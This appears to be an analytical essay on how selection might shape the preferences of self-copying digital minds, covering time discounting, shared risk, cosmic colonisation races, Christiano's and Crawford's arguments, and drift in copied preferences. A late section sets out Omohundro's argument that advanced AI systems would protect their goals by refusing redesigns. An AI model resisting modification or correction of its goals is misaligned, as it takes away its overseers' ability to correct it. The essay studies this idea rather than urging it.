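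The formula becomes very simple for minds with no childhood and no old age. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.05 new copies a period, and 2% of all copies, new and old, are lost each period. The population is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.98 each period, so it grows by about 2.9%. Growth and mortality add up to 4.9%, which is the 5% rate of copying expressed as a continuously compounded rate. This is because a copy made today can produce a twentieth of another copy by the next period, so a copy delayed until then must come with an extra twentieth of a copy to be worth as much as one made today.

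The patience that selection favours depends on how fast minds can multiply. If digital minds could double their numbers every month, selection would favour those that valued a copy made next month half as much as a copy made today. By human standards, that is extreme impatience. A mind that valued the two copies equally would wait too long and end up with fewer copies than its competitors.

When the hardware runs out, the favoured discount rate depends on how the limit stops population growth. If operators delete old copies as fast as new ones appear, growth falls to zero but the death rate rises to match, and the discount rate stays the same. If the limit makes new copies harder to afford, deletions can stay rare and the discount rate falls towards zero. When a deleted copy's savings pass to another member of its lineage, the lineage loses the copy but keeps the savings, so investments of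 that kind need only be discounted for population growth.

Robson and Robalino show that selection can favour flexibility in such cases. In their model, two environments alternate at long intervals, and individuals who can tell which one they are in and choose accordingly outgrow those who always behave the same way. A digital mind that copied itself quickly in a boom and saved in a crowded economy would outgrow one with a fixed degree of patience, provided it recognised the change soon enough.

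Human discounting also varies with age in ways that should not carry over to digital minds. Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit to her survival at age 40 only about half as much as the same benefit now, and that young adults should be less patient than older ones. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, found that an immature organism's time preference depends only on how quickly its body grows, much like the return on an investment. Once it matures, its time preference depends on fertility and survival instead. A copy that starts as an adult would skip the first phase. Chu and colleagues also found that, in a model with one sex and no waste, transfers between generations lead to an interest rate equal to the population growth rate, as Rogers's formula also gives for exact copies.

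### Risks that copies share

The simple sum of growth and mortality fails when many individuals face the same risk at once. Robson and Samuelson give an extreme case. If each individual independently has a 90% chance of surviving each year, a population with enough births can grow indefinitely. If instead there is a 90% chance each year that everyone survives and a 10% chance that everyone dies, each individual's chances are the same, but the population will eventually die out.

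Milder shared risks have a similar effect because growth compounds from period to period. In the second constructed example, good and bad periods are equally likely, and every copy in a lineage goes through the same kind of period.

| | Bold lineage | Cautious lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Good period | × 3 | × 1.5 |
| Bad period | × 0.2 | × 0.9 |
| Average of the two | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Long-run growth factor per period | 0.77 | 1.16 |
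| 1,000 copies after ten good and ten bad periods | 6 | about 20,000 |

Over one good and one bad period, the bold lineage changes by a factor of 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the cautious lineage by 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. The square root of each product is the geometric mean, which gives the long-run growth factor per period. The bold lineage therefore shrinks by about 23% in a typical period, while the cautious lineage grows by about 16%. Starting from 1,000 copies, the bold lineage would typically fall below a single copy after about 27 periods.

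The bold lineage's average size still rises, reaching 12 million copies after 20 periods, because a few very lucky sequences of periods produce enormous numbers. If both lineages live through the same good and bad periods, the bold one is ahead in only about 6% of sequences after 20 periods, and in about one in 10,000 after 100 periods. A mind that tried to maximise its expected number of copies would choose the bold plan and almost certainly end up with none.

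If each copy's luck were independent of the others', the bold plan would be much better. Roughly half the copies would triple in any period and a fifth of the rest would survive, so a large lineage would grow by 60% a period. Selection would then favour a preference for the bold plan, even though the same plan ruins a lineage whose copies all succeed or fail together.

A lineage can also mix the two plans. If it put one copy in seven on the bold plan and reassigned its copies every period, it would grow by about 17% a period, slightly faster than with the cautious plan alone. The copies would have to share their gains and losses, and some would have to accept the dangerous assignment.

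Exact copies are especially exposed to shared risk because they have the same flaws. However, Robson and Robalino describe work by Robatto and Szentes, who found that the difference between shared and independent risk vanishes if time runs continuously and rates of birth and death don't depend on age. Robson and Samuelson later showed that the difference usually returns when these rates do depend on age, for instance because individuals must grow up before they can reproduce. Copies don't have to grow up first, so they meet Robatto and Szentes's conditions.

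The exception covers only risks that speed up or slow down growth for a while, such as a change in the price of electricity, and not sudden losses. Suppose there is a 1% chance each period of an event that destroys 80% of a lineage at once. This lowers the lineage's long-run growth by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if the same danger struck each copy separately. Even ageless minds should therefore be more wary of flaws they share than of ordinary accidents.

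Shared disasters also affect patience. Using birth rates among the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, Robson and Robalino calculate that a human population in which no one died before 45 would grow by about 5.5% a year. Over most of human evolution the growth rate was close to zero, and everyday deaths account for only about two percentage points of the gap. Rare catastrophes could explain the rest if there were about a 5% chance each year of losing half the population. Because such a catastrophe kills people of all ages equally, it doesn't change the trade-off between having a child now and having one later. People would keep a discount rate of 5.5%, which suits the years of growth between disasters. Digital minds that went through long booms and sudden crashes might likewise keep the impatience that suits a boom.

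Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat shared risk differently from risk they face alone. Robson and Robalino report a 2024 experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which people chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box unless the laser hit their stack. Playing alone, they stacked 19.5 boxes on average. They took less risk when 30 other people faced the same laser, even if their own choice had no effect on the others, and the extra caution disappeared when their luck was set to be the opposite of everyone else's. The difference was small, about as large as the usual gap in risk-taking between men and women. The experiment supports the theory for humans, but it can't show what ageless copies would do.

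The research is still active. Cambridge University Press scheduled a book by Robson and Samuelson (2026), *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, for the end of September 2026, with separate chapters on impatience, risk and the two together. According to the publisher's description, economists have reached no consensus on what people's preferences are, despite many experiments. This lack of consensus also makes it hard to test models that try to explain those preferences.

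### Minds that deal with one another

In the models so far, an individual's growth depends on its own choices and on luck. It may also depend on how others respond to its preferences. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, reviewed research on this and found that evolution favours purely self-interested people only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare preference almost never meet each other. If people with a rare preference meet often, evolution favours those who also care to some extent about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, self-interest becomes unstable in nearly all the games that economists study.

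Digital minds might break both conditions. Copies would know each other's starting preferences and would probably often work with members of their own lineage. If outsiders could inspect a mind before trading with it, they could refuse to trade with one that wanted to copy itself regardless of the consequences, even if it had so far behaved just like a less eager mind. Preferences that produce the same behaviour would then no longer be equivalent, because other minds would react to the preferences themselves.

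### Burning the cosmic commons

Saving wins in the first constructed example because the slow starter can still catch up. Latecomers cannot catch up in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998). Hanson modelled interstellar colonists to try to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. A small craft, called a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star system. Its colony grows there for a time and then launches more seeds. No one can enforce ownership of an oasis before arriving, so the first seed to land takes it.

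After enough rounds, the colonists at the front are those whose ancestors kept up the highest average speed. Their problem is to maximise

x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

where x is the distance between one colony and the next, T is the time from one landing to the next, and G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to land at a new oasis. G depends on how long the colony grows, how much each seed costs and how many are lost on the way.

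G equals 1 at the front. If a lineage could keep pace with the front and still land two seeds for every colony, it could use the surplus to leave earlier or fly farther, and pull ahead. Competition therefore favours lineages that trade surplus seeds for speed, until only one seed per colony gets through. The lineages that stay at the front don't multiply there, so the population grows behind them, among colonists who have fallen back.

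Even in this race, making as many copies as possible is a poor strategy. Suppose seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, and only one in a trillion would survive the trip. Making a seed twice as tough halves that risk per unit of distance and raises its chance of surviving the trip to one in a million. Doubling its toughness again raises the chance to one in a thousand. Colonists at the front should be willing to spend as many resources on a thousand of the toughest seeds as on a trillion plain ones.

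Hanson's colonists are also patient in some respects. Under the same assumption of constant risk, those at the front don't launch seeds until growth at their oasis has begun to slow, because the resources they gain by waiting are worth more than the lost time. Once the wave of colonisation has settled into a steady pattern, they have what Hanson calls "infinite patience" for investments whose returns arrive where the front will be by then, however long that takes. They discount only returns that arrive too far behind the front.

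The colonists give up whatever else they could have done with the resources. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists skip resources that take too long to exploit, and colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting.

Hanson's assumptions that technology no longer changes and that colonists are indifferent to risk are open to question. He admitted that the second was doubtful for dangers that strike large regions at once. When a lineage's members share a risk in this way, a gamble that looks good on average can destroy the whole lineage. He also thought a slower wave might follow the first and live on what it had left. If the slower wave started from the same place and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume. Savers might therefore hold a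 large part of the settled universe even if they never reached the front.

Selection also needs many generations to produce the pattern. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations. In its own model, colonists travel very long distances in a single jump, so selection has few generations to work on, and the colonists' first choice of strategy might persist. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate. Selection determines the mix if they compete with little coordination, as genes and tribes do, but it need not if they can agree on a plan and enforce it.

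### When speed pays and when saving pays

The closest equivalent to an oasis for digital minds might be unclaimed computing hardware, or a trade in which the first established lineage keeps out the rest. Suppose the two lineages in the first constructed example have room for only 212 copies between them. They reach the limit in period 20, when the lineage that began with 100 copies has 122 and the other has 90. If each keeps its hardware for good, the fast starters permanently hold a majority that they would have lost 15 periods later without the limit. If the hardware wears out and each replacement goes to the highest bidder, the better-equipped copies can go on gaining, as long as they grew faster because they earned more.

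Whether a limit on resources favours speed depends on what happens to the resources after they are taken. Selection favours speed when resources belong permanently to whoever takes them first, and when they will run out before the savers' higher growth rate can make up for their late start. It favours saving when owners can protect what they save and sell what they don't need, and when enough periods remain for compound growth to overcome a difference in starting numbers. Shared risk also favours saving, at least for a lineage that keeps its reserves where a disaster that destroys its copies can't reach them.

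An economy of digital minds could go through both phases, starting with a scramble for unowned hardware and settling into a market where every machine has an owner. Over the whole period, selection would favour a lineage that rushed to claim hardware while any was left and then started to save, rather than one that always rushed or always saved. The minds in the favoured lineage might have any goal that led them to make this switch.

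## The argument that selection favours patience, not a love of copying

In *Why might the future be good?*, a 2013 blog post, Christiano argued that "what natural selection selects for is patience." He was answering people who expected competition to eliminate empathy and leave only self-interest. On his argument, minds with very different goals might all rush to claim hardware and then start saving. If so, selection would not favour one goal over another, and wanting copies for their own sake would bring no advantage.

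In his example, one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent will gather resources much as its rival does, or organise others to stop the rival, rather than begin by making people happy while the rival expands unchecked. It will start making people happy once it holds a reasonable share of the resources.

Christiano didn't set the argument out formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

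1. Whatever an agent wants the far future to contain, it will get more of it by surviving, gathering resources and defending itself. For a digital mind, this usually includes making copies.
2. Some agents plan well enough to see this and act on it.
3. They can create successors that share their goals.
4. Agents who care mainly about the near term spend resources that others would invest.

The first three premises imply that good planners who care about the far future grow equally fast, whatever they want from it. Under the replicator equation, the relative shares of equally fit types stay the same, so selection is neutral between these planners' final goals. The fourth premise implies that agents with near-term goals become rarer relative to all of these planners.

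Among patient planners, a love of copying is therefore neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. If one in a thousand of them wants copies for their own sake, one in a thousand still will after the impatient minds have dwindled. Christiano instead expected preferences about what happens to oneself, narrowly understood, to die out. An upload who wants a galaxy full of her copies in a thousand years can keep up with the other planners, but one who mainly wants a comfortable decade can't.

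Patience in this sense means caring about distant outcomes, and a patient mind may still copy itself quickly. A mind that cared only about the year 3000 but could double its numbers every month would still discount later copies as steeply as Robson and Samuelson's formula implies, because an early copy makes the lineage larger at every later date. It would slow down only when it expected something else to yield more resources by 3000.

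### Why animals and organisations behave differently

Christiano admitted that history doesn't look like this. He blamed short-sighted motives and unreliable inheritance.

Animals mostly act on drives that respond to their immediate surroundings, and rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome. Selection favoured the drives that happened to make animals multiply. Christiano, like Robson and Samuelson, attributed this reliance on drives to the difficulty of evolving minds that calculate consequences.

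Christiano's impression was that human organisations have a similar weakness. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand for instrumental reasons without compromising their values. He made this observation casually, but he was conceding an important point, that a direct desire to grow wins when competitors plan badly. The first uploads would have human brains and presumably human short-sightedness, so the neutrality he described might not apply to them.

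Even people who plan ahead can't reliably pass on their goals. A mother who wants to shape the distant future through her children can't choose their values. A charitable foundation has to hire staff from the general population, so over the years its values drift back towards the average. Selection can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and in humans neither long-range planning nor any particular long-range goal does so.

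Exact copying would remove this obstacle at the moment of copying, so the argument suits digital minds better than living things. However, exact copying makes every trait heritable, so an unthinking urge to copy would pass from original to copy as reliably as a thousand-year plan. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second premise, that some minds will plan well enough.

### What planning costs

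A mind with a built-in urge to copy itself doesn't have to work out why it should. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers. One has this urge and doubles every month. The other has a growth rate 1% lower because it uses some of its computing power to decide when copying is worthwhile. The first lineage would take about 28 years to become ten times as large as the second. If planning lowered the growth rate by 10%, this would take less than three years.

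This calculation holds conditions constant, which favours the urge to copy. When wages collapse, a lineage that copies out of habit keeps making copies that can't pay for their hardware. If it lost 10% of its members this way and the planners avoided that loss, this would cancel about 15 months of its advantage in the 1% case, but only a month and a half in the 10% case. Drives that need little computation should do best where thinking takes a lot of it and conditions rarely change.

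Planners can also save thought by sharing a simple rule. One of them could work out a rule such as "copy whenever the copy would repay its loan within a year" and give it to all the others, who would follow it without further thought. Most of the lineage would then behave as though it had an urge to copy, while a few members checked occasionally that the rule still served the lineage's goal. Selection could then favour a habit of copying that requires little thought, whatever ultimate purpose the copies served.

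A commenter on Christiano's post asked more generally why planners with stable values should outcompete short-sighted rivals, or even survive alongside them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looked weak in the long run, and could win only through an irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He expected people to handle the danger that values would change during the transition to machine intelligence, though by this he meant only a probability above 50%, not 90%. The commenter then explained that the planners people could build in the time available might be too inefficient to survive competition from other kinds of mind, even if such a planner could manage as a singleton. Many AI researchers, the commenter added, seemed to prefer designs that were a "heuristic soup".

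Fast copying makes Christiano's reply less reassuring. If whoever takes hardware first keeps it permanently, a lineage can win irreversibly without killing anyone. Careless copiers that filled most machines in two years could keep them while better planners were still working out how to build trustworthy successors. Christiano's argument is about a competition that lasts long enough for foresight to become an advantage.

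Some goals may also be harder to protect than others. Suppose a redesign makes minds 5% more productive. A lineage devoted to a particular goal must first check whether the redesigned minds still share it, which may take months. A lineage that wants many descendants, whatever they are like, can adopt the redesign immediately. Selection then favours the less demanding goal even if both lineages plan equally well, which is a direct exception to neutrality. This exception doesn't help minds that want exact copies of themselves, because a redesigned successor isn't an exact copy.

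### Spending on the goal itself

Any mind that wants something besides growth must eventually spend wealth on it, and that wealth no longer earns a return. A lineage that spends 1% of its wealth once stays 1% behind an otherwise identical rival, but one that spends 1% every month has 30% of its rival's wealth after ten years. If pursuing other goals required this kind of repeated spending, selection would favour minds that wanted only growth.

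Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation can expand first and spend resources on its other goals later. He imagined two civilisations expanding into an empty universe, "Eudaimonians", who want worthwhile lives, and "Locusts", who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians could send out probes at nearly the highest possible speed and wait to create worthwhile lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could. Until then, their only disadvantage would be having to carry instructions for what to do afterwards.

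A self-copying probe would need a vast store of software and technical knowledge anyway. Shulman guessed that the Eudaimonians' extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this store and slow the probe's journey by perhaps one part in a trillion, since most of its mass would be fuel and machinery. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Differences in the spacing of stars would matter more. These guesses could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the result much.

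In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide which minds prevail. Shulman argued that selection has only a limited time to act, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. This partly answers McCluskey's worry that the storage taken up by instructions for valuing fun could matter over enough cycles of reproduction, since there may be too few cycles for it to matter.

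Hanson commented that Shulman's strategy could work but would require "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the programming lasts for billions of years.

Not every goal can be postponed. A mind that wants to relieve suffering among people alive today has to spend some of its wealth now, though if it grows rich quickly, a small part of that wealth could do a great deal. Moral limits on how to compete are harder to postpone. A mind that refuses to run miserable copies, when running them would be profitable, gives up that profit for as long as the competition lasts. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identified this kind of inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values as the hardest version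 of the problem. Selection can be neutral only between goals that allow the same conduct during the period of growth.

A love of copying is usually compatible with that conduct, because useful copies advance the goal and also earn money. It could also become common once growth ends, without selection favouring it. Suppose two patient lineages finish growing with enough wealth to run a million minds each, and each needs only 100,000 for its work. One loves copies and runs the full million, while the other runs 100,000 and spends the surplus on telescopes. The two lineages are equally fit as measured by wealth, but 91% of all minds now belong to the one that loves copying.

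### Crawford's fanatics

Christiano used the claim about patience to support an optimistic forecast. He reasoned that if values about the long term will dominate, the future depends on what people want for the long term, and most of that is fairly benign. People seem to judge more generously when they think about the distant future, and they rarely want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guessed that a bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own ideal, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

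Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objected that some of the people who care most about the distant future are fanatics. He used the replicator equation to model "aligned longtermists", who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, and "shorttermists", who don't care much about the far future. A group in this model can grow by winning converts as well as by having descendants.

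Without fanatics, the aligned group always takes over if it grows faster, but Crawford misstated how long this takes in one case. He wrote that a group starting at 1% of the population, with a growth rate of 1.1 a year against 1 for everyone else, would reach 5% within 7 years. His equation gives about 16.5 years, and a share of only 2% after 7. If the same advantage took a decade to build up instead of a year, reaching 5% would take 165 years, not 70. He was correct that with a growth rate of 1.5, the group reaches 10% in about 5 years and 60% in about 10.

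He then added fanatics, who start at 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8, while the aligned group starts at 1% and grows at 1.5. His equation gives these shares:

| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |

The aligned share peaks at just over 20% shortly after step 8, when the fanatics already make up half the population. It then falls, even though the aligned group keeps growing as fast as before, because the population as a whole is now growing faster.

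Selection still favours patience in this run. The shorttermists nearly vanish, and the fanatics who replace them care intensely about the future. But Christiano's hope that the patient will also be kind fails. The run also doesn't refute the claim that selection is neutral between final goals, because Crawford assumed that fanatics grow faster rather than deriving it. If both groups grew at 1.5, the aligned group would stay five times as large as the fanatics and end with 83% of the population.

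A patient mind that wanted the universe filled with copies of itself would probably count as a fanatic in Crawford's sense. In this example, such minds would end up as about a sixth of the population if they grew no faster than other planners, and nearly all of it if they grew 20% faster. The disagreement is about whether a final goal can make them grow that much faster.

Crawford thought a permanent lead was equally implausible for any one fanatical group and for aligned longtermists. In an appendix, he let ten fanatical groups take turns growing fastest. At each step, one of them grows at a rate of 2, the other nine at 0.8, and the aligned group at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the aligned one, yet by his equation the aligned group rises from 5% to about 95% after each of the ten has had one turn, because its steady rate is higher than each fanatical group's average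 rate.

Crawford's reasons for expecting fanatics to grow quickly mostly concern human recruits. Fanatical movements attract people in frightening times by offering simple ideas and a sense of belonging. These reasons matter less for minds that multiply by copying themselves, because such minds don't need converts. But Crawford also argued that aligned longtermists would hesitate before taking any drastic step, because they care about the scale of what could go wrong and know they may be mistaken about both the consequences and their own values. This reason does apply to digital minds. An upload unsure whether a million copies of herself would be a good thing might make ten and wait to see how they got on, and a less scrupulous rival could be running a million copies of itself by the time she decided. Her doubts come from her final goal, so in her case that goal does affect growth.

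Crawford went further and doubted that people who care about the future would have more influence on it than people who don't. He gave the example of Donald Trump, whom he called a probable shorttermist whose withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects. This shows that someone can change the distant future without meaning to, but not that short-term preferences become more common as a result, as selection for them would require.

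He concluded that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to the growth rates, and so nobody should be confident that the future will be good. That seems right for the model, which takes the growth rates as inputs and doesn't explain where they come from. Later research has not established what the rates are. In a keynote in December 2025, Beren Millidge described the scenario with many competing AIs as "still fairly underexplored".

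### Why long-term plans seldom win today

If selection reliably rewards patience, patient institutions should already own a large part of the world. Investment returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth, so an institution could cheaply buy influence over the future by saving for the long term. In his blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asked why so few institutions do this.

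He also pointed to the record of large projects. About 8% of world production goes into projects costing more than a billion dollars each. These tend to take many years, overrun their budgets and lose money overall, while quick experiments often pay off well. This is stronger evidence against plans that require one enormous effort over decades than against long-term goals, since a mind that cares about the year 3000 could work towards its goals through a series of quick experiments.

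Hanson saw an exception in religions and ideologies, which give up a lot in the present to teach the young and convert outsiders. He considered three explanations for why long views have not won out in the rest of culture. Genes may still control how much people discount the future, even though culture changes faster than genes do. Humans may be so bad at long-term planning, and so likely to steal or mismanage what others have saved, that cultures have come to discourage it. Or cultures may not yet have found good ways to make long-term plans. He leaned towards this last explanation, which implies that long views might still win out later.

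These explanations would apply differently to digital minds. If genes set human discount rates because children share only half of a parent's genes, that discount would not apply to exact copies. A commenter on Hanson's post instead thought people save little mainly because their future selves will be old. Software need not age, so this explanation also predicts less discounting among digital minds. Poor planning would be harder to avoid, at least for uploads, who would begin with human reasoning abilities. Theft by trustees might be easier to prevent, because an upload could entrust her savings to her own copy, which would protect her plan as long as the copy still shared her goals.

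## Whether a preference survives copying, learning and redesign

A lineage of digital minds can lose a preference for copying through copying errors, value drift as its members live and learn, or deliberate redesign. An upload's copy could lose her goals in the same ways, which matters if she entrusts it with her savings. Theory is most developed for copying errors, but these errors are probably the smallest danger to software.

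### Copying errors and the error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen found that the mutation rate limits how much information a genome can hold, as *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, the fittest genome disappears even though it still reproduces faster than its competitors, because too few of its offspring are accurate copies.

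Jain and Krug (2006), in *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, derive the threshold for the simplest case, in which one "master" sequence has an advantage and all the others are equally fit. Suppose the master has N letters, and each has a small probability μ of changing during copying. The chance that all N letters come through unchanged is about e^(−μN). If the master leaves W₀ offspring for every one that another sequence leaves, then W₀e^(−μN) of them are accurate. The master persists only if this number exceeds 1, which means that

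μN < ln W₀

The left side is the average number of errors per copy. A master that reproduces twice as fast as its competitors can tolerate about 0.69 errors per copy, while one that reproduces only 5% faster can tolerate 0.049, or roughly one error in every 20 copies.

Living things differ widely in how accurately they copy their genomes. Jain and Krug list 6.5 errors per copy for Qβ, a virus with a genome of about 4,500 letters, and 0.0025 for the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is a thousand times longer. The error threshold also depends on how much harm each error does. If each error reduces fitness by the same factor, regardless of how many there already are, some of the population keeps the master sequence at any mutation rate.

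A digital mind would be a much longer sequence than any genome. Suppose it is a million billion bits long, its copying preference gives it a 5% advantage, and an error in any bit would destroy the preference. For the preference to last, the copying error rate would have to stay below about one in 20 million billion bits. The real limit would be far looser, because most bits presumably wouldn't affect the preference.

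Software could probably meet even the strict requirement. Bostrom relied on error-correcting codes and on checking each copy against the original. The simplest such code stores every bit three times and reads whichever value appears at least twice. If each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Checks reduce the risk further. If one copy in a thousand contains an error, and each of three independent checks misses one faulty copy in a thousand, one copy in a trillion is both faulty and undetected. Bostrom also suggested encrypting the control systems of tiny self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy a machine instead of producing a working variant.

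Researchers who study evolution in self-copying computer programs usually have to add copying errors on purpose. But checking a copy against its original only shows that the two match. If the original's preferences have already drifted, a perfect copy preserves the drift.

### Drift against selection

Bostrom thought it much harder to control what happens to a mind after copying. Through ordinary growth or ideas picked up from others, a mind could develop a preference it showed no sign of at the start. He worried about minds becoming fitness maximisers, but a mind can also lose its desire to copy itself. An upload who is eager to copy herself at 30 may want no more copies by 50 because she has tired of their company.

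A hypothetical example shows how far selection can offset drift. Suppose minds with a copying preference ("copiers") leave w = 1.05 descendants for every one that an ordinary mind leaves. In each generation, a fraction m of the copiers' descendants lose the preference and then reproduce at the ordinary rate. Ordinary minds never acquire the preference.

If copiers make up a share x of the population, then for every mind alive now, the next generation contains w(1 − m)x copiers out of a total of wx + (1 − x) minds. Dividing the first number by the second gives the copiers' new share:

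x′ = w(1 − m)x / (1 + (w − 1)x)

When copiers are rare, the denominator is close to 1, and their share grows only if w(1 − m) exceeds 1. With w = 1.05, m must therefore be below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. The share stops changing when the denominator equals w(1 − m), which happens at

x = (w(1 − m) − 1) / (w − 1)

For m = 1%, this is 0.0395/0.05, or 79%.

| Share of copiers' descendants who lose the preference each generation | Copiers' final share of the population |
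|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 4% | 16% |
| 4.8% or more | 0% |

*Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) gives the same formula for copying errors, with the proportion of accurate copies in place of 1 − m. Drift therefore has the same effect on the population as inaccurate copying, but checking the copies does not reduce it.

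Whether the preference survives depends heavily on how much it helps a lineage grow. If copiers left twice as many descendants as other minds, the preference would survive as long as fewer than 50% of their descendants lost it each generation. If 1% lost it, copiers would still make up 98% of the population. But if copiers left only 0.5% more descendants than other minds, a 1% loss each generation would eliminate the preference.

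The share of copiers approaches 79% slowly. Copiers who start at 1% of the population need about 127 generations to reach half. The share settles at 79% wherever it starts, so if the whole population starts with the preference, the share falls towards that level.

Copying quickly also helps a preference last, because minds drift as they gain experience and have less time to change before they pass the preference on. This matters because the formula uses losses per generation. Suppose 1% of minds lose the preference each year. A lineage that copies itself every month loses less than 0.1% per generation, while one that copies itself every five years loses about 4.9%. With the same 5% advantage per generation, the first lineage keeps the preference almost intact and the second slowly loses it.

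### Strong preferences and stable ones

A population can lose a preference without shrinking. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes an error catastrophe, in which a slower but more reliable type displaces the fittest one, from extinction, in which no type can replace itself. In the example above, the descendants who lose the preference still live and copy themselves at the ordinary rate, so the number of minds could keep growing.

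Bull and colleagues compare types by their replacement rate, which is fitness multiplied by the proportion of offspring that keep their parent's type. A moderate but stable preference can therefore outcompete a strong but fragile one. Suppose enthusiastic copiers leave 1.05 descendants each per generation, but 4% of those descendants lose the enthusiasm, while mild copiers leave 1.03 and only 1% lose the preference. The replacement rates are 1.008 for the enthusiasts and about 1.020 for the mild copiers. The mild copiers double their numbers relative to the enthusiasts about every 60 generations, even though each enthusiast leaves more descendants. Selection among digital minds might therefore favour whichever attitude to copying is hardest to change by persuasion.

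This assumes that a lost preference never comes back. Jain and Krug make a similar assumption for genes, because in a long genome a random error is very unlikely to restore one particular sequence. Preferences are easier to regain. An ordinary mind might start to want copies because it admires someone who has many, or because a lender persuades it.

If one ordinary mind in a thousand acquired the preference each generation, the copiers' share at m = 1% would rise only from 79% to just under 80%. At m = 5%, where the preference would otherwise vanish, about 11% of the population would have it. Bull and colleagues show that a strict error threshold exists only when there is no back mutation. If ordinary minds can acquire the preference, heavy drift makes it rare but does not eliminate it.

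Copies may also drift together, since identical minds with similar experiences seem especially likely to change their preferences for the same reasons. Suppose copiers usually lose 1% of their descendants to drift, but once in every 100 generations an idea spreads through the population and 99% of their descendants lose the preference at once. The average loss is only about 2% a generation, well below the 4.8% threshold. Yet the preference eventually dies out if nobody reacquires it, because the rare collapses undo more growth than the quiet generations provide. The same effect ruins a lineage whose copies all share a risk.

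### Why a mind might protect its goals

The strongest reason to expect less drift in future minds is that they might not want to drift. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. An agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If it wants many copies of itself, it has a reason to refuse a redesign that it predicts would remove that goal, because it would expect fewer copies as a result. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them.

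This reasoning gives a mind more cause to preserve a desire for copies than a habit of making them. A mind that copies itself only to finish a research project will protect the goal of finishing it, but has no reason to keep copying once that stops helping. A mind that wants copies for their own sake has a reason to protect that desire through every redesign. So this desire may last longer within a lineage than instrumental copying does, even where selection favours neither.

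The argument also assumes that a mind knows what its goals are. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) says that self-improving systems first have to clarify their goals. A system that wants to play both chess and checkers must decide how much weight to give each. It can do this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An upload would start with a human's jumble of wants. If she liked having copies but disliked competing with them for work, she might resolve the conflict by removing her liking for copies, while keeping some of her other goals.

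A goal may give its owner a reason to change it. Suppose a criminal threatens to delete a thousand copies of an upload unless she pays. If she could give herself an overwhelming aversion to paying, and prove that she had done so, there would be no point in threatening her, and her copies would be safer. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their own utility functions.

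A more serious limitation is that goal protection applies to whatever goals a mind currently has. Once an upload has drifted away from wanting copies, she has the same reason to resist regaining the desire as she once had to resist losing it. Protection slows further change but doesn't restore the original preference. Bostrom pointed out that a population's values would last only if its members lived indefinitely without changing their preferences, if they reproduced almost entirely in ways that passed those preferences on undiluted, or if at least as many individuals converted to those preferences as away from them.

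### Redesigns that no one can check

A mind can protect its goals only if it can predict how a redesign will affect them. Bostrom doubted that minds could always do this. The uploads he describes exchange mental modules, add new abilities and strengthen existing emotions, and these changes might together have effects that nobody predicted from each one alone. For example, a module for negotiating loans might work perfectly in testing and still make its owner care more about money than about making copies of itself.

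Competition makes such changes hard to refuse. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if some alterations raised productivity at the risk of insanity or changed values, competitive pressure could force most minds to adopt them. When wages barely cover the cost of running a mind, a slightly less productive lineage may be unable to pay for its hardware.

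Suppose each redesign makes a lineage 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, but has a 4% chance of removing its copying preference. After 50 redesigns, the lineage is about 117 times as large as if it had refused them all, with a 13% chance that its members still want copies for their own sake. The expected number of descendants with the preference is about 15 times as high, so a mind that cared only about that expected number would accept the redesigns. But it would probably end up with no such descendants, because all its copies would receive the same redesigns and keep or lose the preference together.

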